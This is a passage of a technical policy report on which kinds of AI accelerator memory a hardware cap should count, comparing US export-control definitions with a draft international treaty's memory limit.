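# Which kinds of memory a cap on AI hardware should count

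## What memory does in an AI system and what a memory cap would limit

A large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output becomes useful. Companies train and run models on accelerators, which are processors built or used mainly for the arithmetic that models need. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) quotes an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue. Accelerators are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

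An accelerator also needs memory to hold the model and supply its numbers during the calculation. An international agreement to limit AI hardware could therefore cap memory as well as, or instead of, arithmetic speed. Its drafters would have to specify which memory counts. This is hard because AI machines use at least half a dozen kinds, and the fastest delivers data thousands of times faster than the slowest.

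### Capacity and bandwidth

Memory capacity is how much data a memory holds, in gigabytes (GB). Memory bandwidth is how much data moves between memory and processor each second, in GB/s or TB/s (1 TB is 1,000 GB). Capacity determines which models fit and how many users a machine can serve at once, while bandwidth determines how quickly the processor gets through the data. *High-bandwidth memory*, a glossary entry from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the same distinction. The H100 has 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, the figures used to model AI hardware in *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026). At that rate, it can read its entire memory about 42 times a second.

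The two main kinds of memory here are SRAM (static random-access memory) and DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). SRAM is on the processor die and is extremely fast, but each bit takes up a lot of silicon, so a chip has room for little of it. DRAM is on separate dies. It is slower to access but stores far more data per dollar.

Nearly all leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM in unusual packaging. Manufacturers stack the DRAM dies vertically, run tiny wires up through the silicon and place the stack in the same package as the processor. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, attribute HBM's speed more to the number of wires connecting it to the processor than to the speed of each wire. More than a thousand wires run between the processor and a single stack of HBM3E, the generation before today's HBM4. A circuit board cannot carry wiring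 that dense, so the processor and stack sit on a base called an interposer. Manufacturers build upwards because the stacks also have to sit along the processor's edge, where space is short.

In any type of DRAM, capacity and bandwidth tend to rise together, because each added stack or chip brings its own wires. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new inference chip, says that designers who use HBM, graphics memory or low-power memory "buy bandwidth via capacity". A cap on gigabytes would therefore also limit bandwidth if the memory is conventional DRAM. This does not hold for SRAM, because a tiny amount of it supplies very high bandwidth.

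### What fills the memory

An AI system's memory first has to hold the model's weights. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes, so the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take 140 GB. That is more than one H100 holds, so an operator has to split the model across at least two. Storing the weights less precisely reduces the memory they need. "GPTQ: Accurate Post-Training Quantization for Generative Pre-trained Transformers" describes a method that cuts each weight to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. At four bits, the same model's weights take 35 GB.

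A model that is answering someone also has to keep track of the conversation. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token so far, each layer of the model stores two sets of numbers, the keys and the values, which later tokens consult through a mechanism called attention. This store is the KV cache. Patel and Singh give its size for one conversation at 16-bit precision:

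KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The leading 2 covers keys and values, and the final 2 is the number of bytes used to store each number. "Heads" are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the formula gives about 0.33 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of about 128,000. Older designs needed much more cache. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-3 would need 618 GB of cache, compared with 350 GB for its weights, though the model could not accept text that long.

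Each user needs a separate cache, so spare memory limits how many people one machine can serve at once. *FlashAccel* (2026), a proposal for flash-based accelerator memory, gives the example of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model that fills about 64 GB of an H100's 80 GB. The remaining 16 GB has room for eight conversations of 8,000 tokens, at about 2 GB each.

Training needs much more memory per parameter than serving does. For each weight, the training software computes a gradient, a number that indicates how the weight should change. It then passes the gradient to an optimizer, the procedure that makes the change. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Most developers also train in mixed precision: they do the bulk of the arithmetic in fast 16-bit numbers but keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because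 small updates would otherwise disappear in rounding. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) sets out the resulting bill:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for the 16-bit gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit master copy
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages, at 4 bytes each

The total is 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same sum and credits the convention to the paper on ZeRO, a technique for splitting training memory across many accelerators. Splitting reduces the amount each accelerator holds but doesn't change the total.

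One draft treaty sets a limit of 1,280 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough memory to hold the training state of 80 billion parameters. For serving, it could hold the weights of a 640-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, or a 2.56-trillion-parameter model at four bits, though neither would leave room for KV cache. A capacity limit is therefore at least eight times tighter per parameter on training than on serving.

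The 80 billion figure is a rule of thumb and could be too high or too low. It leaves out activations, the intermediate results a training step must keep until it has computed the gradients, so a real training run would fit fewer parameters. Activations can be large. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the memory saved by storing them in 8-bit form at about 16 GB per GPU for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model.

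By contrast, storing fewer bytes per parameter lets the same memory hold more parameters. *MegaTrain* (2026) counts a minimum of 12 bytes, without the separate master copy, which would raise the figure to about 107 billion parameters. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces Adam training to 7 bytes per parameter while preserving model quality, or 5 bytes if the software discards each gradient as soon as it has used it. At 5 to 7 bytes, 1,280 GB holds the state of roughly 180 to 260 billion parameters. A developer also need not keep all of this in fast memory. *MegaTrain* describes training models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU by offloading, which means keeping data in slower memory until the accelerator needs it.

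### How bandwidth limits the speed of output

A model answers in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. During decode it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token has to wait for the one before. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call decode inherently memory-bound. The reason is that producing a single token means reading every active weight from memory, along with the whole KV cache, and then doing very little arithmetic with each number. This gives a ceiling on speed for one conversation:

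tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ (bytes of active weights + bytes of KV cache)

An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits occupies 16 GB. When the conversation is short, an H100 running this model can generate at most about 209 tokens a second (3,350 GB/s ÷ 16 GB). A single ordinary server memory module, which Ma and Patterson rate at 51 GB/s, would allow about three. For Llama 3 70B spread over four H100s, the ceiling is about 96 tokens a second at the start of a conversation. It falls to about 73 when the conversation reaches 128,000 tokens, because the cache then adds 42.9 GB to every pass.

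Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few, so only some of their parameters are active for each token. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion of them per token. It needs 93 GB of capacity but reads only about 26 GB to produce a token. Because these models need a lot of capacity relative to the bandwidth they use, large, slow memory is more useful to them than to a conventional model of the same size.

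The arithmetic units are mostly idle during decoding. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 295 for each byte it reads from memory. Decoding for one user takes only about one operation per byte (a multiplication and an addition for each 2-byte weight), so the chip runs at about a third of one percent of its peak. Operators reduce this idle time by batching, which uses each pass through the weights to serve several users. In the Qwen3-32B case above, one user could get at most about 51 tokens a second. With eight users, each pass reads 80 GB instead of 66 GB, and the maximum combined output rises to about 335 tokens a second. Extra memory capacity allows a bigger batch, so it raises output even where bandwidth stays the same.

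These are ceilings, and fast hardware can fall well short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models serving one user on four Nvidia GPUs. The L4, a modest card with 300 GB/s, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, and the H100 only 27%. The H100's datasheet bandwidth was eleven times the L4's, but it delivered less than four times as much. A cap based on datasheet bandwidth would therefore limit what a machine could do at best, which may be the safer choice but will overstate the performance of some machines.

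### The kinds of memory

The DRAM types below store data in much the same way but differ in their packaging, the number of wires to the processor and the speed of each wire.

HBM is the fastest of these memory types and is still improving quickly. The table takes its HBM3E figures from Micron's *HBM3E Product Brief* (2023). HBM4 doubles the number of data pins per stack to 2,048. Samsung started mass production of HBM4 in February 2026 (Samsung 2026), and Micron's *High-bandwidth memory* lists a competing stack in high-volume production. In June, SK hynix sent customers samples of HBM4's successor, HBM4E, that run at 16 gigabits per second per pin, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026). If HBM4E keeps the 2,048 pins, each stack would provide about 4.1 TB/s.

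GDDR (graphics memory) consists of single chips soldered to the board around the GPU. Wccftech's *Micron Confirms 24Gb GDDR7 Modules With 36 Gbps Speeds* gives a bandwidth of 576 GB/s for four of the fastest chips, or 144 GB/s each. The versions Micron was rolling out in April 2026 run somewhat slower, according to TrendForce's *Micron Enters 3GB GDDR7 Race, With Production Underway* (2026).

LPDDR (low-power DRAM) comes from phones and laptops, where manufacturers solder it in place. A new module standard, SOCAMM2, makes it replaceable in servers, as AMD's *A Look Ahead* (2026) explains. HotHardware's *Micron Unveils First-Ever 256GB LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 For Huge Memory Capacity Gains* describes the largest such module. Evertiq (2026) reports up to 2 TB of memory and 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth for each of Nvidia's Vera server processors. We derived the table's figure of 150 GB/s per module by assuming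 that eight modules supply that bandwidth.

DDR5 is the ordinary main memory, or host DRAM, of a server's central processor (CPU). The upper figures are for a module that Micron was sampling in May 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Micron Redefines AI Performance With Sampling of 256GB DDR5 Server Module* (2026). CXL (Compute Express Link) is a standard that lets processors reach memory outside their own board, and Samsung describes how several servers can share one pool of this memory. The CXL bandwidth figure is for a slightly older product, described in Converge Digest's *Micron samples CXL 128G and 256G memory expansion modules* (2023).

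Finally, a few accelerators keep most or all of their working data in SRAM. They include NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU and a processor the size of a dinner plate that the American company Cerebras makes from a whole silicon wafer. ServerNews' *Cerebras представила ИИ-стойки CS-4 с тремя разогнанными царь-ускорителями WSE-3 Turbo* (2026) lists the Cerebras processor's memory capacity. Its memory bandwidth is a third of the total that 凤凰网科技's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026) lists for a three-wafer system.

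| Type | Capacity per device | Bandwidth per device | Where it sits | Swappable? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 24 or 36 GB per stack | over 1.2 TB/s | In the processor's package | No | Micron |
| HBM4 | 24 to 36 GB per stack | 2.8 to 3.3 TB/s | In the processor's package | No | Samsung, Micron |
| GDDR7 | 3 GB per chip | 112 to 144 GB/s | On the board around the GPU | Only by desoldering | Wccftech, TrendForce |
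| LPDDR5X | 64 GB per package, 256 GB per module | about 150 GB/s per module | On the board near the processor | Only in module form | HotHardware, Evertiq |
| DDR5 | 64 to 256 GB per module | 51 to 74 GB/s | In slots beside the CPU | Yes | Ma and Patterson, I-Connect007 |
| CXL-attached DRAM | 128 or 256 GB per module | up to 36 GB/s | In a plug-in module, over a PCIe link | Yes | Samsung, Converge Digest |
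| SRAM, Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB per chip | 150 TB/s | On the processor die | No | NVIDIA |
| SRAM, Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB per wafer | 43,200 TB/s | On the processor die | No | ServerNews, 凤凰网科技 |

### Why cap memory, and what makes the definition hard

The technical case for a memory cap follows from the idle arithmetic units. If memory determines how large a model can be and how fast it answers, limiting memory limits both, even for someone with processors to spare. A cap also has practical advantages. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that three companies (SK hynix, Samsung and Micron) control 97% of HBM wafer production and that HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip. Manufacturers make HBM separately from the processor and join the two later, so a regulator could count stacks at a small number of factories. An inspector could also check a machine's memory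 capacity without seeing what software it runs.

A memory cap would not permanently fix the size of models, however. Patel and colleagues observe that developers build larger models whenever new HBM arrives and drop their memory-saving tricks, then have to rediscover them when memory runs out. Developers would presumably return to these tricks under a cap, and Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues' reduction from 16 bytes to 7 suggests how much memory they could save. *LIMINAL* (2025), an analysis of the limits on serving speed, finds that arithmetic and the time chips spend synchronising with one another matter as well as memory bandwidth and capacity. A memory cap therefore looks more useful alongside a cap on arithmetic speed than in place of one.

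A memory cap has to define which memory it counts, because the same capacity can come with very different bandwidth. About 1,280 GB could be assembled from thirty-six 36 GB HBM4 stacks, with a combined bandwidth of up to 119 TB/s. That is enough to deliver all the weights of an 80-billion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits per parameter, about 740 times a second. Twenty-seven graphics cards with sixteen GDDR7 chips each would hold about as much and provide up to 62 TB/s, enough to deliver the weights about 390 times a second. Five of the largest DDR5 server modules would also hold about as much, but at 0.37 TB/s they could deliver the weights only about twice a second.

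A definition that covered only HBM would miss the graphics cards, which offer half the bandwidth. Buyers and suppliers would then have a strong reason to switch to those cards, and companies have reportedly worked around a similar rule before. AI Frontiers recounts that after the United States restricted exports of standalone HBM stacks to China in December 2024, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached stacks loosely to very simple processors, so that the product looked compliant and the buyer could remove the memory.

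A definition that covered all memory would be too broad. It would treat five server modules as equal to 36 HBM stacks. It would also count the memory in high-end servers unrelated to AI, which AMD notes may contain terabytes of DDR5. Databases and web services run on such servers.

Four candidate definitions mark out the choices between these extremes:

1. The *HBM-only count* includes stacked high-bandwidth memory and nothing else.
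2. The *accelerator-memory count* includes all DRAM attached directly to an accelerator, whatever its type.
3. The *bandwidth test* includes any memory that a processor can reach faster than a stated speed.
4. The *all-memory count* includes all memory an accelerator can use, but gives slower memory less weight.

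## Definitions already written in US export rules and a draft treaty

Anyone drafting a memory cap can borrow from existing texts. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, has written two definitions directly relevant to AI memory. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, have drafted a treaty that includes a memory limit.

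An export rule determines whether a product may go to a particular buyer, so a yes-or-no test is enough. A cap has to add up memory across a machine or building, so it needs both a test for which memory counts and a quantity to total. The US export rules supply only the test.

### December 2024: bandwidth per square millimetre

The older definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which added entry 3A090.c to the US list of controlled goods. The entry covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" (the bandwidth of the stack or package divided by its area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Capacity is not a criterion, so the entry treats a 24 GB stack and a 36 GB stack the same if they have the same bandwidth and area.

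The bureau chose density over plain bandwidth because a chip designer could get around a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. If the limit were 500 GB/s per stack, a manufacturer could replace one stack of 1,200 GB/s with three stacks of 400 GB/s, each a third of the size. Every small stack would pass, and the processor would still receive 1,200 GB/s. This would not work under a density test, because bandwidth and area shrink together, leaving the density unchanged. Density also reflects how little room there is for memory along the processor's edge.

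Under a technical note in the rule, DRAM above the density line counts as HBM whether or not it follows the HBM specification published by JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the rule by departing slightly from the specification and calling the result something else. In effect, the bureau defines HBM by performance, so new kinds of stacked DRAM would count only if they exceeded the density line. SRAM would not count at any speed, because the note covers only DRAM.

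### How far each kind of memory lies from the line

The bureau said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded 2 GB/s per square millimetre, and that this threshold would not cover ordinary consumer DRAM. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* puts the area of a DRAM die in an HBM stack at 100 to 125 mm², roughly the footprint of the whole stack. At Micron's 1,200 GB/s, an HBM3E stack of that size has a bandwidth density of 9.6 to 12 GB/s per square millimetre, well above the threshold.

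The package sizes for the other two kinds are assumptions. For GDDR7, the table uses about 12 by 14 mm, the package size of GDDR6, the previous generation of graphics memory. For LPDDR5X, it uses 12 by 15 mm. The LPDDR5X bandwidth is a quarter of the 150 GB/s derived earlier for a server module, because the largest module holds four packages.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area at which density would equal 2 (mm²) | Likely area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Compared with the line |
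|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E stack | 461 | 231 | 100 to 125 | 3.7 to 4.6 | About twice |
| HBM3E stack | 1,200 | 600 | 100 to 125 | 9.6 to 12 | Five to six times |
| GDDR7 chip | 144 | 72 | 168 | 0.86 | Less than half |
| LPDDR5X package | 37.5 | 19 | 180 | 0.21 | About a tenth |

The third column shows that the assumed package sizes would have to be far too large to change the results. A GDDR7 chip's package would have to shrink to 72 mm², less than half the assumed size, to count. An LPDDR5X package would have to measure little more than 4 mm on a side. Some LPDDR5X packages have twice as many data pins, but doubling the bandwidth would still leave the bandwidth density at about a fifth of the threshold.

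A line at 2 therefore falls in a wide gap between the slowest HBM and the fastest graphics memory. That makes it a good basis for an HBM-only count, because few products are close enough to the line to dispute. But the gap is not permanent, because graphics memory 2.3 times as fast as today's best, in the same package, would cross the line. The definition would then include memory that the bureau meant to leave out. Including it might be welcome under a cap, but that should be a deliberate choice.

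The rule controls HBM with a density above 2, but it also contains a licence exception with a threshold of 3.3. Under the exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security allows some HBM below 3.3 to ship without an individual licence. The buyer must be the designer of the chip that will contain the memory, and the stacks must go directly to the plant that packages it. The Next Platform mistook 3.3 for the control threshold and concluded that HBM2, at about 3.1 by its estimate, would not be controlled. Because HBM2 is above 2, it needs either a licence or the exception. A treaty with one threshold for what counts and another for lighter treatment should clearly distinguish the two.

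The exception requires the exporting company to track the HBM stacks it sends to a packaging plant and those that come back, and to resolve or report any discrepancies. Inspectors enforcing a cap could use the same kind of ledger to count HBM before it goes into finished chips.

A treaty should not copy one weakness in the measurement rule. If a stack is already inside a package, the exporter must use the area of the package. Read literally, this means an HBM3E stack would fall below the threshold in a package larger than 600 mm² (about 24.5 mm on a side), even though its memory and speed are unchanged. Measuring the area of the stack itself, wherever there is one, would fix this.

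### The exclusion for packages that mainly process

The rule leaves out packages that combine HBM with a processor if their dominant function is processing, because an agency has to put each product under one heading of an export list and other paragraphs of 3A090 already cover finished AI chips. Those paragraphs classify chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is arithmetic speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, and by TPP divided by die area. The bureau reasoned that these controls would be sufficient once the memory was part of a chip, so it aimed 3A090.c at HBM sold on its own.

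As an exception to the exclusion, the rule still covers HBM permanently attached to logic that serves as a control interface. Every HBM stack has a layer of logic at the bottom that manages traffic to and from the processor. Without this exception, a seller could have argued that this layer made the stack a combined memory and logic device.

That leaves a gap between the headings, because a package with plenty of HBM and a slow processor can count as a processor under one paragraph and be too slow for the others to cover. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, which summarises The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, Samsung and SK hynix HBM has reached China inside packages with cheap processors slow enough to export legally. The exclusion thus made the memory's legal status depend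 on a processor that hardly mattered to the buyer.

It was also the second such episode. In February 2026, AI Frontiers reported that SemiAnalysis believed the authorities had contained the earlier Taiwanese trade, based on the revenues of the companies involved returning to normal. AI Frontiers warned that the incentive for such trade would remain, and the later reports suggest that it did.

Part of the trouble may be that the technical note gives no test for "dominant function". One could reasonably argue that processing is not the dominant function of a package built to carry memory across a border, so 3A090.c already covers it. But a customs officer would need a way to decide. Cost is a poor guide, because HBM makes up a large share of the cost of even a genuine AI chip. A ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed would be easier to apply. An H100 has about 0.21 GB/s for each point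 of TPP, and a package with the same memory and a tenth of the arithmetic speed would have about 2.1.

The drafters of a cap do not have to sort products under headings, so they can count memory wherever it is. If they copy the density test in 3A090.c, they should leave out the processing exclusion, because it would exempt the HBM in every H100, which is the memory a cap is mainly meant to cover.

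The opposite mistake is to count memory only once it is attached to a processor. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung HBM stacks before the United States announced the 2024 controls, and that Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly acquired another 7 million in the month before the controls took effect. It estimates that these stacks could supply about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. A cap that covered only memory in working machines would not include any of these stacks until they were installed. Drafters could either count loose stacks toward a country's total or require owners to declare them.

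### A test for the factories that make DRAM

The December 2024 rule also changed the definition of "advanced-node" DRAM. The United States restricts sales to factories that make advanced-node chips, and the bureau had previously identified advanced DRAM by the spacing of its circuit features, with a limit of 18 nanometres. Factories could meet that limit and still fit in much more memory by using more compact cells or stacking dies. The old definition also did not cover HBM.

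The bureau replaced it with two alternative tests: a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or more than 0.288 gigabits of memory per square millimetre. The bureau soon tightened both. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the revised figures as 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, and reports a third alternative test of more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (the stack's vertical wires) per die.

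A cap on capacity in gigabits per square millimetre would not separate HBM from slower memory. A 36 GB HBM3E stack holds 288 gigabits, or about 2.3 to 2.9 per square millimetre. A 64 GB LPDDR5X package, at the size assumed above, holds about 2.8. Both far exceed the limit, although the HBM is more than thirty times as fast. Manufacturers also stack low-power memory, to increase its capacity. The via test comes closer to identifying HBM, and an inspector could apply it to a sample without running the memory.

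The rule is also inconsistent about units. Its limit is in gigabits, but the accompanying note, as the bureau's preamble describes it, measures memory density in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. A 24 GB HBM3E stack has a density of at least 1.5 in gigabits, well above the original limit of 0.288, but at most 0.24 in gigabytes, which is below it. Nobody seems to doubt which unit the bureau meant, but treaty parties who distrust each other might dispute it.

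### January 2026: total DRAM bandwidth

Thirteen months later, the United States relaxed its policy on selling AI chips to China, using a definition that covered more kinds of memory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case, where previously they presumed they would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. The bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Their makers list bandwidths of 4,800 and 6,000 GB/s respectively, so the limit is just above the bandwidth of chips already on the market.

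Total DRAM bandwidth is all the bandwidth between a chip and its DRAM, whether the DRAM is in the same package (such as HBM) or outside it (such as GDDR). The notes give these types only as examples, so LPDDR also counts. Other notes specify when DRAM that a chip reaches over a network counts. The definition is close to the accelerator-memory count, but the unit is gigabytes per second instead of gigabytes.

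A single GDDR7 chip therefore falls outside the 2024 definition but inside the 2026 one. The difference makes sense because the bureau was controlling a component in 2024 and a finished product in 2026. The important measure for a finished product is how quickly data reaches the processor, so it would be strange to leave out graphics memory, especially as Nvidia has turned to GDDR7 for chips aimed at the Chinese market.

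However, the limit may not affect every type of memory it includes. A graphics card with sixteen of the fastest GDDR7 chips has a total bandwidth of 2,304 GB/s, about 35% of the limit. Exceeding 6,500 GB/s would take 46 such chips around one processor, compared with six HBM3E stacks or three HBM4 stacks. The limit also applies to each processor separately, so exporting a thousand of these graphics cards would not exceed it either. The rule separately limits total exports of a product to China to half of what its maker has shipped to American customers, but the bureau measures those totals in TPP. None of these rules adds up memory across machines.

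The rules cover capacity in much less detail. An applicant must report the chip's "copackaged DRAM capacity", and an independent American laboratory must confirm the figure before export, but the notes do not define the term. In its ordinary sense, the term excludes GDDR, so an applicant would report 2,304 GB/s of bandwidth but no capacity for a graphics card with 48 GB of GDDR7. Drafters of a capacity cap could fix this with one sentence that counts the gigabytes of every DRAM chip whose bandwidth is included in total bandwidth.

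The memory definitions would also need to specify whether bandwidth means the theoretical maximum or the rate a chip delivers in use. For arithmetic speed, the American rules use the theoretical maximum and assume that it equals the highest value the manufacturer claims. Neither memory definition includes a similar instruction. The theoretical maximum is the better choice for a cap, even though chips can fall well short of it, because delivered bandwidth depends on the software and an owner could make it look low.

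The testing requirement shows that this kind of definition is practical to enforce. The laboratory may check a sample from each batch, but it must choose the sample itself and have no financial stake in the sale. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. Treaty inspectors could use a similar procedure, although rival countries would be unlikely to accept laboratories that were all headquartered in one country.

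### November 2026: a threshold without memory

Based on the available descriptions, the latest US rule does not appear to have changed either definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and its summary mentions no new test for memory. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not include a memory definition in its list of the main changes. The law firm puts the threshold for the new licence requirement at a combined TPP of 12,000,000 and says the requirement excludes HBM classified under 3A090.c.

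That threshold equals about 758 H100s, which together hold about 61 TB of HBM. A data centre could double each processor's memory without getting any closer to the limit. This is a reasonable choice for a rule about access to computing power, but it shows that even regulators who have defined types of memory still measure large installations only by their arithmetic performance.

The rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that their owners have networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A memory cap would need a similar provision, or an owner could stay under it by dividing a machine between two buildings.

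### A draft treaty with a limit in gigabytes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where large groups of AI chips are. The draft agreement calls such a group a "covered chip cluster" and allows it only in monitored facilities.

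A cluster is covered if it exceeds either of two limits:

- a computing capacity of 16 H100-equivalents, which is a TPP of 253,184
- "accelerator memory" of 1,280 GB, the amount in sixteen H100s with 80 GB each

Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their enclosures total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Scher and colleagues chose limits that ordinary people would almost never reach by accident, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

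Exceeding either limit is enough for hardware to be covered, so the memory limit can only add to what the computing limit covers. How much it adds depends on the hardware's ratio of memory to arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory. Under the computing limit alone, an owner could keep sixteen H200s outside a monitored facility. The memory limit reduces that to nine, because ten would exceed it with 1,410 GB.

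The memory limit was added later. The earlier version counted only computing capacity, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Using a simulation that extrapolates published experiments to larger scales, MIRI estimates that adding the limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and make such training much easier to detect.

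The draft treaty still treats memory as secondary. Scher and colleagues write that high-bandwidth memory is important in training but matters less overall than the number of operations per second. This is defensible because they want to limit how much training anyone can do, and they measure training in operations. The argument is weaker for running models, which the draft largely leaves unrestricted, because decoding depends mainly on memory bandwidth. But the draft's definition of training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers by decoding and learns from their scores. As developers do more reinforcement learning, memory should matter more to training.

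### What "accelerator memory" might mean

The draft treaty does not define "accelerator memory." MIRI's post describes the change as covering clusters with more than 1,280 GB of *high-bandwidth memory*, but the new clause it quotes uses the term *accelerator memory*. The two terms cover the same memory in sixteen H100s, because HBM is the only DRAM attached directly to an H100, but they cover different memory in other hardware.

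The 27 graphics cards from the previous section, with sixteen GDDR7 chips each, hold 1,296 GB. If accelerator memory means any memory attached to an accelerator, the cards exceed the limit by 16 GB and their owner has to move them to a monitored facility. If it means only HBM, none of their memory counts, and only their arithmetic speed can make them a covered cluster. MIRI's cost estimate may not hold under this narrower reading, which would leave some hardware with no memory limit.

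A broader reading of the phrase could also count the server's main memory, since an accelerator can use it. Two ordinary eight-GPU servers with 2 TB of host DRAM each would then hold about 5,280 GB, more than four times the limit, although the memory on their sixteen H100s alone is exactly at the limit. A single Nvidia Vera server processor with its full 2 TB of LPDDR5X would exceed the limit with no GPU attached, if the processor itself counts as an AI chip.

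The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines AI chips to include hardware that was not designed for AI but that someone could effectively repurpose for it, and it leaves more precise wording to an annex. They accept that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and they rely on computing capacity to sort them. This works for a limit on computing, because a slow processor adds little to the total however it is classified, but it fails for a limit on memory, because a slow processor can have a very large amount. The outcome of a memory limit could therefore depend on which hardware counts as an accelerator.

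On-chip memory raises the same question, because SRAM on an AI processor is accelerator memory in any ordinary sense but is not HBM.

A court or inspectorate would probably start from the clause rather than the blog post. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters give a term its ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's purpose, and turn to the drafting history mainly when the result is unclear or absurd. The ordinary meaning of "accelerator memory" covers more than HBM, but a government that wanted to keep its graphics cards out of the count could cite MIRI's own explanation. The clause's purpose also does not settle whether host DRAM should count.

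Two smaller faults are easy to fix. The clause sets the memory limit at "16 H100-equivalents", but the draft defines an H100-equivalent only as a unit of arithmetic speed, so the amount of memory is clear only from the later mention of 1,280 GB. It would be safer to state 1,280 GB in the limit itself. The two texts also give slightly different computing totals. The post gives a TPP of 253,440, apparently because it rounds the H100's speed from 989 to 990 trillion operations a second.

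Leaving the definition to be settled later is risky because the draft treaty provides no quick way to change definitions. The head of the coalition's technical body could immediately change the size of a covered cluster if delay posed a security risk, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. This emergency power does not cover definitions. The technical body could propose a new meaning for accelerator memory, but the United States or China could veto it. If a new kind of memory appeared that the existing definition did not cover, the coalition could quickly lower the 1,280 GB limit for the memory it already counted, but could not quickly add the new kind.

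## Graphics memory and cards modified to hold twice as much

Graphics memory (GDDR) is the most likely replacement for HBM under a cap that counts only HBM. Nvidia already sells AI processors that use it, and Chinese companies have ordered millions of them. But tens of millions of gaming computers use the same memory, and it would be unreasonable for a treaty to require inspecting those. A cap should count GDDR only when enough cards are in one place to matter.

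### How a bandwidth limit replaced HBM with GDDR7

The clearest case of substitution began with the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within earlier US limits on arithmetic speed. Though slow at arithmetic, it was well suited to decoding because it had 96 GB of HBM and 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than an H100. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China would require a licence. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The government's stated concern was that such chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence. Nvidia (2025)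 took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments after losing the market for them.

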